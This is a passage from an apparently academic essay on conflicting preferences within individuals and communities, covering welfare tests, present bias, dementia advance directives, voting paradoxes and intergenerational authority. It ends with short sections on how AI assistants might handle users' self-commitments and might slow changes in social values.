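The test works less well when information would change what the person cares about. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, imagines someone who would lose all desire to read and learn if she already knew everything publicly known. This is no reason for her to stop reading now. Thoma suggests that information should correct how a person pursues her fundamental interests without altering those interests. This resolves the example, because the woman's curiosity is a fundamental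 interest, but someone still has to decide which of a person's interests are fundamental.

Calm reflection is another common test. It gives a plausible verdict on Fernando's dinner, since the wine had nothing to do with the merits of the charity. But people can reflect calmly and still settle a conflict arbitrarily. Infante and colleagues discuss an example from Leonard Savage, the founder of one version of expected utility theory, who considered two pairs of gambles:

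| | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second pair | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Savage preferred the certain prize in the first pair and the chance of the larger prize in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that

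0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000)

and the second implies the opposite. Savage redescribed the gambles as prizes on 100 lottery tickets and saw that in each pair only 11 of the tickets made any difference. He then asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his preference in the second pair and felt that he had corrected an error.

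Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but deny that it revealed the only correct answer. Savage had added a third preference to two that conflicted, and decided to trust the new one. Someone equally calm could trust a different preference, or decide that the original two were acceptable together and the theory was too strict.

A third test is whether a person endorses their own desire. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one hates his craving and wants a different desire to govern what he does. Frankfurt called this kind of want a second-order volition, and thought it explains why the craving is in some sense not the man's own. That seems right for the unwilling addict. In the 1970s Amartya Sen proposed the more flexible idea of ranking whole preference orderings. A woman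 who eats meat daily might rank a vegetarian's ordering first, that of someone who eats meat once a week second, and her own last.

But others shouldn't always act on the ordering she ranks highest. If she wishes she liked lentils but still dislikes them, a host who serves them is acting on a preference she only wishes she had. Sen introduced these rankings mainly to describe moral commitments, and they are less suited to deciding what to serve someone for dinner.

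Endorsement can also favour the worse of two desires. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and thinks himself wicked when his sympathy for Jim stops him. His considered view came from a slave-owning society, and his sympathy is the better guide. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it needs some further source of authority. Bernheim and Rangel's argument about choices between choices raises the same difficulty.

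One might therefore exclude preferences that result from manipulation, though some of them still deserve respect. If a fundraiser staged the photographs that moved Fernando, he has good reason to ignore the wish they produced. But if a girl's parents tricked her into taking piano lessons and at forty she loves playing, it would be absurd to disregard that love because of the trick.

It is also hard to say what a choice free of influence would be. In a well-known example from Thaler and Sunstein, customers tend to take whatever food a cafeteria displays most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so customers have no uninfluenced choice for her to respect. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, though the probabilities were the same. Daniel Hausman and Brynn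 Welch distinguish rational persuasion from methods that exploit flaws in people's decision-making. This distinction identifies some clear cases of manipulation, but a doctor must still choose how to describe the treatment.

The narrowest test is whether a person correctly understood her options. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice if she was mistaken about them because she wasn't paying attention, forgot something, forecast the consequences wrongly or was slow to learn from experience. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. A visitor who steps in front of a car this way hasn't shown that he wanted to be hit. Thoma's example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie for an inferior dessert because she doesn't know that mince pies contain no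 meat.

Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence other than choices to help decide which choices to respect. Suppose someone chooses x after hearing both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark the second time, the person may not have been able to read that part, so Bernheim and Rangel would respect the choice of x. They define a mistake as a choice that was made under suspect conditions like these and contradicts choices made under better ones. When the evidence is weaker, they would label a choice provisionally suspect and check whether including it changes the conclusions.

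This test often leaves conflicts unsettled. In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Both groups were deciding between the same mug and the same sums, so there is no misunderstanding to correct. A person who would value the mug at $3 in one situation and $7 in the other is left with both valuations. But when the test does exclude a preference, it does so for a reason the person herself would accept, without anyone having to judge what is good for her.

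### The long-run criterion

Present bias sets the plans a person makes in advance against what she wants when the time comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, represent it with the formula

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is the person's utility in period t, and δ is an ordinary discount factor. β, which is at most 1, reduces the value of all future utility relative to the present. If β is 1, there is no present bias and her plans are consistent. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *long-run criterion* measures her welfare with β set to 1. They imagine a period 0 in which she has nothing to decide and so no present pleasure to favour.

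In one of their examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss the game held on the day he chooses. The paper will be worth 12 to him if he writes it on Friday and 18 if he writes it on Saturday or Sunday. He loses 3 by missing Friday's game, 8 by missing Saturday's and 13 by missing Sunday's. There is no ordinary discounting, so his long-run utility is 12 − 3 = 9 for Friday, 10 for Saturday and 5 for Sunday.

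Suppose β is ½ and he doesn't foresee his own bias. On Friday, writing at once is worth ½ × 12 − 3 = 3 to him and writing on Saturday is worth ½ × (18 − 8) = 5, so he waits. On Saturday, writing at once is worth ½ × 18 − 8 = 1 and writing on Sunday is worth ½ × (18 − 13) = 2.5, so he waits again and writes on Sunday, the worst of the three days. If he had foreseen this, he would have written the paper on Friday, because on Friday writing at once is worth 3 to him and writing on Sunday is worth only 2.5.

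The next table compares Saturday with Sunday from each self's point of view, assuming that the reward comes after the weekend and that no self cares about past costs.

| | Write on Saturday | Write on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's self | 5 | 2.5 |
| Saturday's self | 1 | 2.5 |
| Sunday's self | 9 | −4 |
| Long-run utility | 10 | 5 |

The unanimity condition can't rank the two days, because Saturday's self prefers Sunday. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this gives too much power to a single objection when almost all the other selves agree. The long-run criterion ranks Saturday first. If the other selves share the remaining weight equally, a weighted average does too, unless Saturday's self has more than about 84% of the weight. So in this case one can reach their conclusion while still counting everyone's present-biased preferences.

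The selves also partly support their criterion. When all the costs and rewards of two plans lie in the future, β reduces them equally, so the person ranks the plans just as the long-run criterion does. She departs from it only when some cost or reward falls in the present. Bernheim and Rangel provide a different justification. When they count only choices that commit a person to a complete plan, the first self's preferences determine which plan is best. If the first period is short, that self's bias affects very little of the plan, and the result is close to the long-run criterion.

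Critics object that the criterion favors the planner over the self who lives through the moment. Someone who means to leave a party at eleven, stays until three and is sorry the next morning may have had the best night of her year. Sunstein, quoted by Mitrouchev and Buonomo, asks why her views before and after such an event should have authority over her view during it. He thinks that answering this requires an external standard of what makes her life better. Bernheim, they report, complains that people who use terms such as "present bias" and "self-control problems" have already assumed that the planner is right. One could equally well say that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and think about it too abstractly from a distance, and, as Bernheim and Rangel say, patterns of choice can't settle which description is right.

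The long-run verdict can also be close. Voorhoeve (2012), in *Response to Rabin*, considers a smoker over three periods.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Plain total | Total with period 1 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never smoke | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Always smoke | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 | 27 |

Doubling the present has the same effect on the ranking as setting β to ½. In period 1 the smoker prefers to smoke, but beforehand he would have preferred never to start. Voorhoeve argues that he may be reasoning well, fully informed and in control of himself, and simply care more about whatever pleasure is present. If so, his choice is voluntary, and a government can't justify taxing cigarettes as protecting him from choices that aren't really his. It can still help him restrain himself. Voorhoeve cites an Australian rule requiring gambling providers to let customers exclude themselves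 from a venue or product.

If the smoker's judgement is clouded or his will is weak, Voorhoeve would allow taxes, but only where education and self-restraint don't work. Telling people about their own bias can even do harm. Someone who wrongly expects to keep up an exercise programme may start it and find that she enjoys it, but she may never start if she knows that she will probably give up in the second week.

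### Is there a rational self underneath?

*Preference purification* is economists' term for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what a person would have chosen without those mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, appeal to the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser inside each person, held back by ordinary psychology. Economists describe that psychology in detail, including its biases and lapses of attention, but they offer no psychological account of the agent.

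Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues doubt that the reflective system is this agent. It evolved later, probably to help the automatic one with difficult problems, so there is no obvious reason to think it can rank every option by itself.

They test the idea with Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is more prominent. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But if nothing in his reasoning determines how to weigh health against pleasure, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. Joe's purified preferences would then depend on the display just as his actual ones do.

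Hausman, whose defence of purification was one of their targets, replied that purification needs no inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it and regrets every binge. One can say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without assuming that part of her mind has already worked this out. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticised. Hausman's example is convincing, but mainly because the woman's knowledge, concerns and regrets all count against the binge, whereas Joe has no such settled attitude to appeal to.

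Another reply defines purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were consistent, whatever process produced them. This also avoids assuming an inner agent, but it doesn't determine which consistent preferences to choose. Savage, for example, could have made his preferences consistent by changing his mind about either pair of gambles.

Thoma presents defenders of purification with a dilemma. If people actually have their latent preferences in mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If latent preferences are only what a person would want in other circumstances, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. But Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids this dilemma. It can start from a person's desires about the features of the options, such as sweetness or healthiness, without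 assuming that the person has a complete ranking. It discards only clear mistakes and leaves options unranked where the remaining choices conflict.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, agrees with the critics that there may be no true preferences. Someone who always chooses by following a checklist can behave exactly as if she were maximising a utility function, though she has no such aim. So even perfectly consistent choices wouldn't prove that an inner rational agent exists.

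The critique counts mainly against economists who expect that removing mistakes will leave one complete and consistent set of preferences. It is weaker against the tests themselves, because a tourist can look the wrong way by mistake without having a perfectly rational self inside him.

### Binding a later self

Some people try to settle the conflict in advance by making a choice their later selves can't undo. Parfit's Russian nobleman does this by signing away his future estates. He tells his wife that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing.

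Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. The wife may feel that the middle-aged man can't release her from her promise to hold him to the gift, because she made it to the young man, who is no longer there. On Parfit's view this way of speaking can be reasonable, since the two selves are only weakly connected. But many would say that she made the promise to her husband, who is still her husband after changing his politics.

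None of the tests settles the matter. Both the young socialist and the middle-aged landowner may be calm, understand what the document does and endorse their own ideals. The older man might claim that running an estate has made him better informed, and the younger might answer that wealth has corrupted his older self. The peasants' interest in getting the land is a reason for the gift, but it doesn't give either self more authority.

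The smoker who asks his friend to refuse him cigarettes is an easier case than the nobleman, because the smoker will be glad of the refusal once the craving passes, whereas the nobleman may never return to his old ideals. This suggests that others should enforce a commitment only if the selves before and after the conflict agree. But in 1984 the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski found that many women who preferred, a month before giving birth, to avoid anaesthetic wanted it during active labour and again preferred to avoid it a month afterwards. Few people would conclude that a doctor should refuse a woman in labour, even though her earlier and later selves agree. She has to bear the pain, and at that moment she knows better than they do what it is like.

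### Advance directives in dementia

An *advance directive* is a document in which a person says what medical treatment she wants if she can no longer decide for herself. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. She couldn't follow the books she read, but she enjoyed painting and peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposes that, years earlier, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has an infection that antibiotics would cure.

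Dworkin argues for the earlier Margo. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life as a whole go well. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, but she had one when she signed the directive, and she thought years of dementia would spoil that life. Dworkin thinks autonomy is valuable because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Since the present Margo can't do that, he concludes that respect for autonomy gives no reason to follow her present wishes over the directive. He admits that others may find it very hard to let such a cheerful patient die, but he thinks treating her would violate her autonomy.

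In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that Margo's present interests should have priority over an earlier choice that no longer means anything to her. People who sign directives often know little about dementia and may wrongly expect it to be miserable. A doctor can correct the misunderstandings of a competent patient who refuses treatment, but by the time a directive applies, the patient can no longer have that discussion. Dresser also doubts that most people see their lives as a single story that a bad ending would spoil. Many take life as it comes, and want to be comfortable and well cared for. On some theories of personal identity, the woman who signed the directive may not even be the same person as the patient it would allow to die.

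The two Margos meet different standards. The Margo who signed was reflective and endorsed her own values, but she had never experienced dementia. The Margo with dementia can't reflect on her life, but only she has lived with the condition. Neither will be able to compare the two perspectives. Dworkin relies on the earlier self's capacity to judge, and Dresser relies on the later self's experience.

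The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later questioned Dworkin's sharp division. She argued that some patients still value things, such as helping other people, after losing the ability to plan their lives. Someone else can then work out how to act on those values. For such a patient, the directive conflicts with present values as well as present pleasures.

### Consent, capacity and reversibility

Doctors and courts usually handle these conflicts through *capacity*, the ability to understand a decision, weigh the information and communicate a choice. In this report's terms, capacity determines standing. A patient with capacity can refuse treatment for foolish reasons and can cancel her own directive. If she loses capacity, her wishes may still be evidence of what would be good for her, but they no longer decide her treatment. The rule is workable, but a small decline in memory can move a patient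 from full authority to none.

Later behaviour can also matter in law. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal of treatment is invalid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. The Act doesn't specify whether this includes things the person does after losing capacity. If it does, Dresser could argue that Margo's enjoyment of life invalidates her refusal. Dworkin could reply that Margo can enjoy her life without having changed her mind about dementia.

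Consent is only of limited help, because somebody has to decide which version's consent counts. The gambler consents to his exclusion on Monday but objects at the casino door on Friday. His consent on Monday is evidence that he foresaw Friday's objection and wanted others to ignore it. The wording of a directive therefore matters. If Margo wrote that she wanted no treatment even if she seemed happy, she had considered the situation she is now in. If she wrote only that she feared years of distress, her directive gives little guidance now that she is content.

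A decision-maker has a reason to prefer options that leave room for correction. If Margo's carers cure her infection, they can reconsider at the next one, which they can't do if they let her die. But if the earlier Margo was right, treatment also does irreversible harm, because it gives her another year of the life she wanted to avoid.

When a decision is repeated, a delay can let people commit themselves and still leave them a way out. For example, the gambler might be allowed to cancel his exclusion only by asking and then confirming a week later. He could then return to the casino after a lasting change of mind, but not on a passing urge. The same delay would distinguish the smoker from the nobleman, who would still want his land back after a week or a year. A delay can't help when the later self will never be able to reconsider, or when waiting a week amounts to a refusal, as in childbirth.

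### Deciding on someone else's behalf

Someone who decides for another person has to rely on choices that person made for himself, and these can mislead. Bernheim gives the example of a man who always divides a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, because he would then have no reason to feel guilty. Asking him whether he would rather choose for himself or have someone else give him everything doesn't help, because he would be responsible for that choice too and might again choose the equal division out of guilt.

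When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as in advanced dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is intact. If the person's feelings are also unusual, as when someone is paralysed by an anxiety attack, they suggest asking what a person with sound judgement would choose if she had those same feelings. In Margo's case, this test would probably favour the antibiotics, since it gives great weight to how her life feels now. Dworkin would object that it leaves out what she believed about her life as a whole.

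Professionals must often produce a usable ranking from answers that conflict. A doctor might adjust a patient's answers to fit expected utility theory so that she can compare two treatments. Infante and colleagues call this *regularising* the data. They compare it to recording a single address for a worker with two homes because an economist's model allows only one. They accept the practice as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. This condition also gives her a reason to tell him which answers she changed, if he can discuss them.

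AI systems face such conflicts whenever a user's impulses and stated goals diverge. Kanwal and Tran want these systems to keep the development of people's preferences coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation. These tests are much the same as those above, and they can conflict. Suppose a man tells his assistant to block videos after eleven at night, and at half past eleven asks for one more. His earlier instruction has no effect if the assistant always follows his latest one, but if it always enforces the block, he can't change his mind, even when he is calm, knows he will be tired tomorrow and thinks the video is worth it.

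The assistant could copy the gambler's scheme. It would block videos only if the user had asked it to, remind him of this when he objected, and let him cancel the rule the next morning. This respects his ability to restrain himself without assuming that every goal outranks every impulse. But he would also miss the film on a night when watching it was the better choice.

His later opinion may not show whether the arrangement was right. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. After a year, a man who kept to his rule may value early nights more, while a man whose assistant always gave in may value late films more. Both could sincerely approve of how their assistants had treated them.

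## Communities whose stated preferences conflict

A person with conflicting preferences holds all of them herself, but a community's preferences can conflict even when each member's are consistent and nobody has changed her mind, because different people may make up the majority on each question.

### Three measures that nobody wanted together

Suppose a town has only three voters, who hold separate votes on whether to build a swimming pool, a library and a park.

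| | Pool | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | yes | yes | no |
| Second voter | yes | no | yes |
| Third voter | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each measure passes by 2 to 1, so the town builds all three, although nobody voted for that combination. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1998) named this problem in *The paradox of multiple elections*.

The result can even be the exact opposite of the most common ballot. Suppose eleven people vote on four measures. Three people reject them all, and the other eight reject one each, with two people rejecting each measure. Every measure passes by 6 to 5, though the most common ballot rejected all four. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that even the combinations closest to the winning one may get no votes. For example, if five people each vote for three of five measures, every measure can get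 three votes. All five would then pass, although nobody voted for more than three.

In November 1990 Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that none matched the county's majority on all 28. This is weak evidence by itself, since 28 yes-or-no questions can be answered in 268 million ways. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are a better example. Majorities approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters chose. About 26% voted for all three and 25% against all three.

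Whether this is a fault depends on how the measures are related. Brams and colleagues show that voting on each measure separately selects the combination that agrees with the voters' ballots on the most points in total. Building all three projects agrees with each of the town's three voters on two points, for a total of six. Building only the pool and the library agrees with the first voter on three points and with the others on one each, for a total of five. If the projects are independent and matter equally, building all three is a reasonable compromise. But if every voter thinks a third project would bankrupt the town, they would all prefer any two projects to all three, so building all three violates the unanimity condition.

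Voting on whole packages would avoid this. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve as many packages as they like, or having them rank the packages and combining the rankings with the Borda count. They think ranking could become burdensome with more than about eight packages, and three yes-or-no measures already produce eight. With more measures, someone would have to decide which packages to offer, and that person would have considerable power over the result.

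Majority cycles are a special case of the paradox. Suppose someone asks the retiring man, in each of his contexts, whether he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. His three rankings give the same patterns of answers as the town's three ballots. The majority answer to each question is yes, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Brams and colleagues give an example from 1846, when the House of Representatives considered banning slavery in any land acquired from Mexico. A political scientist's reconstruction of members' preferences implies that majorities preferred funding the negotiations with the ban to funding them without it, funding them without the ban to doing nothing, and doing nothing to funding them with the ban.

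### Consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Communities also have to give reasons for what they do, and majorities can accept the reasons for a decision while rejecting the decision itself. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

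| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | no | no |
| Second judge | no | yes | no |
| Third judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even if every judge in a contract case reasons correctly, different majorities can find that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. He then wins if the court votes only on the verdict, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

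Voting on the premises can even produce a decision that everyone opposes. In another of their examples, employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if convinced that the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. If three employees each doubt a different point, a majority accepts each point, yet all three oppose the sacrifice. Their agreement resembles the spurious unanimity of the woman's two moods about the film, since each employee objects for a reason the other two think mistaken.

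List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that work for any combination of consistent opinions, treat all members alike (*anonymity*) and treat all statements alike (*systematicity*). No such rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements that includes everything those judgements imply.

The court's table is enough to prove this for three members. Under the two conditions, whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many members accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there wasn't both a contract and a breach. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three statements and contradicts itself. If two votes aren't enough, it rejects all three. Because its judgements have to be complete, it must then accept that there was both a contract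 and a breach. But that implies that there was a contract, which it has rejected.

The theorem resembles Arrow's, and groups can get around it in similar ways. They can let one member decide, or give some questions priority and derive the other answers from them. Majority voting also gives consistent judgements if the members' opinions happen to fit a certain pattern. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side of those who answer no. With an odd number of members, the middle member is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgements are as consistent as hers.

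The same problem can develop over several months. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence and in September on whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party refuses to borrow. A third of its members want only the tax cut, a third want only the defence spending, and a third want both and accept the other cuts. The party approves the tax cut and the defence spending and rejects the other cuts, each by two to one. It cannot carry out all three decisions, although each member's own views are consistent. If it treats earlier votes as binding, the order of the votes determines its policy. Voting in the order above would force it to cut other spending, but voting on other spending first and taxes second would force it to give up the extra defence spending.

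### Counting reports or counting people

A community's members may also contradict themselves, so whoever combines their preferences has to decide whether to work out what each member wants first. Suppose a council asks residents to choose between plans A and B. One resident sends four letters supporting A, and two others send one letter each supporting B. If the council pools the letters, A wins by 4 to 2. If it first works out what each resident wants, B wins by 2 to 1. The second method is better if residents are entitled to an equal say, because the first resident's extra letters are evidence only of what she wants.

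Choosing between the methods is harder when everyone reports equally often. Suppose the council asks each of three residents five times. The first chooses A every time, while the other two each choose B three times and A twice. Pooling the answers favours A by 9 to 6, but settling each resident's view first favours B by 2 to 1, because each narrow preference for B becomes a full vote. B is the right result if those two residents chose A only by mistake, but if they really want A in some circumstances, counting them wholly for B discards part of what they want.

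Averaging avoids this conflict as long as every member has the same total weight. If the council averages the share of each resident's answers that favour A, A gets (1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 60%, the same as in the pooled answers. The order matters in this example only because a majority vote within each person ignores the size of her majority. If the council averages the letters in the same way, A gets only a third, so the resident who wrote four times gains no extra influence.

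### Can one generation bind the next?

Counting residents rather than letters still requires a list of residents, which changes over time. Suppose 60 of a community's 100 voters support a law. Over the next twenty years, 30 supporters and 10 opponents die, and 40 young people replace them, of whom 10 support the law and 30 oppose it. The community now opposes the law by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind. The Australian reversal, by contrast, happened because people changed their voting intentions.

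In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that only the living have standing. He wrote that the earth belongs to them "in usufruct", a legal term for the right to use property without owning it. In his view, one generation therefore has no more authority over the next than one independent nation has over another. If Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", its successors would owe the lenders nothing.

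Jefferson calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. Using a French table of deaths by age, he found that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should lapse after that time. But he counted everyone who could have voted on a decision, including those who opposed it. His imaginary society has 348,417 adults, and 18,675 people come of age each year. If a law passes with 51% of the vote and its supporters die at the average rate, they will make up less than half of the adults within five months.

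Jefferson thought a later generation's power to repeal laws wasn't enough, because unequal representation, factions that capture assemblies, and bribery could keep a bad law in force even when most people opposed it. Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) that the same obstacles could stop a community from renewing a good law. He also warned that property rights would be in doubt whenever laws came up for renewal, and that the country might be left without a government.

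Madison also thought the dead could have a claim on the living. People who enjoy the improvements their ancestors made owe something for them, and a debt contracted to repel an invader may benefit people not yet born. This is close to Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle, under which Blandine owes something to the selves who studied for her. But Madison thought the burdens passed on shouldn't exceed the benefits, a limit that Pettigrew's principle lacks. He also asked why a majority may bind a minority. If every obligation needed express consent, each young person would have to accept every existing law when they came of age. Madison concluded that people accept laws tacitly unless they object. But someone may stay silent because objecting is useless.

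Many writers defend constitutions by comparing a people with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes an early version from Spinoza, who pointed out that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but didn't let them repeal established laws. Elster also explains why he had become less convinced by the comparison. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and adds that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears. A majority that expects to lose the next election can use a constitution to restrain its opponents.

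The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has two further objections to the comparison. Ulysses knew that the song would cloud his judgement, but citizens who disagree about rights may all be thinking clearly, when they adopt a constitution and when they later want to change it. And Ulysses's crew only had to follow his instructions, whereas judges have to decide what a constitution means. As Estlund explains, Waldron therefore trusts legislatures more than supreme courts. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's argument that majority voting respects people by giving each person's view equal weight. If changing a constitution takes a two-thirds vote, views don't have equal weight, because each vote against a change cancels two votes for it.

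A majority can't vote without rules about who votes, when, and how to count the votes, and it must inherit most of these rules from earlier generations. If this year's majority abolishes elections, next year's majority will have no way to act. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people now. According to a summary on adambrown.info, he answers that accepting an inherited constitution protects the procedures of democratic debate. This argument strongly supports entrenching the right to vote, but it gives much less support to entrenching a limit on taxes, because later majorities could still govern without one.

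In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) questions both sides' assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If it needn't be, a constitution could commit people who had no part in writing it. Someone would still have to show why those people should accept this particular commitment.

Future members have the least power, because they can neither vote nor object. Jefferson and Madison both thought present voters should take account of future members, but drew different conclusions about debt. Present voters also help determine who will belong to the community later, for instance through immigration law, so many future members are choice-dependent in the same way as Aneri's police self.

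A fourth candidate for standing is a random sample of citizens who study a question and discuss it before voting. Sampling error is manageable, since the initial views of 200 randomly chosen people would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the whole population's. After the discussion, however, the sample represents what the population might think after similar discussion, not what it thinks now. The sample's verdict is therefore valuable evidence, but that alone doesn't give the sample authority over the people who weren't chosen. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might help a group avoid the discursive dilemma by bringing opinions closer together, but they acknowledge doubts about whether it does.

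### How far a community resembles a person

Elster warned that treating a community as one large individual can be very misleading. The main reason is what philosophers call the *separateness of persons*. Parfit imagines letting a child suffer a hardship for a larger benefit, which goes either to the same child as an adult or to someone else. Suppose the hardship lowers well-being by 5 and the benefit raises it by 8. Total well-being rises by 3 in both cases, but most people think it matters who benefits. John Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore this difference because they take a principle that suits one person and apply it to a whole society.

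Parfit replies that a benefit to a stranger can't *compensate* the child for the hardship but may still *outweigh* it morally, and that these two ideas are easy to confuse. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor accepts some costs without compensation. Parfit also denies that adding up different people's benefits means treating humanity as a "super-person". A utilitarian might instead think that each life is less unified than it seems, so the boundaries between lives matter less. Parfit admits that the same thought could lead someone to demand more fairness between the parts of a single life, but he thinks it supports utilitarianism more strongly. Even if he is right, a past self can't ask later selves to justify the costs it bore for them, as a person can ask her neighbours.

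The theorems about selves apply equally to citizens, because they assume only that several sets of preferences must be combined into one decision. Many of them were originally about groups, including Harsanyi's theorem and the result that averaging patient and impatient members creates present bias. The paradoxes about groups also apply to a single person. If a woman's judgments in three different moods conflict in the same way as the judges' did, and she follows the majority on each question, she will accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

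Most of the arguments about how to weight a person's selves don't apply to citizens. Pettigrew gives a self less weight the more its values differ from the present self's, but a majority that did this to dissenting citizens would be rigging the vote. A resident's weight also shouldn't depend on how many years she has lived in the town. Equal weights are easier to defend for citizens than for selves, because citizens, unlike moods, are distinct, countable individuals. The objections about fairness and tactical voting are also stronger for citizens.

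A person can also resolve contradictions in a way that a community can't. If she notices that she accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, she can consider all three together and change her mind about one. None of the court's judges holds contradictory views, so the court can reconsider only by following another procedure, which also needs a rule for combining opinions. On the other hand, citizens who are alive at the same time can compensate one another. If the new pool disturbs its neighbours, the town can pay them, but Aneri's present self will never receive anything from the police officer she may become.

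### AI systems and changing norms

Developers who train an AI system on people's judgements face a problem like Jefferson's, because users' values may change after the training data is collected. Tomašev and colleagues argue against treating the values recorded in that data as a permanent target. They simulate personal assistants that slow changes in individual users' values, and their simulations also cover whole communities.

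In their model, people move towards the values of their social contacts as well as towards those that suit their own circumstances. Suppose two people are linked, and their circumstances favour values of +1 and −1 on some scale. If the social pull is s and the pull of their own circumstances is w, they settle at plus and minus

w / (w + 2s)

When the pulls are equal, they end up at +⅓ and −⅓. As the social pull grows, both approach zero, an average that suits neither of them. Tomašev and colleagues call this *normative mode collapse*. But when circumstances are fixed, as they are here, each assistant eventually learns its user's values exactly and stops pulling on them, so social pressure alone causes the collapse. In an extension of the model, values that developers build into every assistant can also draw groups together, even if the groups have little contact. Tomašev and colleagues therefore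 suggest that developers might write principles that vary with context.

Assistants have a larger effect when institutions follow public opinion. If outside pressures would change a society's norms at speed v, the actual speed is

v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

where κ is how fast institutions follow the public, α is the strength of the assistants' influence and λ is how fast they update their picture of their users. Suppose κ equals w. Without any influence from assistants, norms change at half the speed v. With the paper's default influence they change at a third of v, and with five times that influence at a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*, because people and institutions slow each other down.

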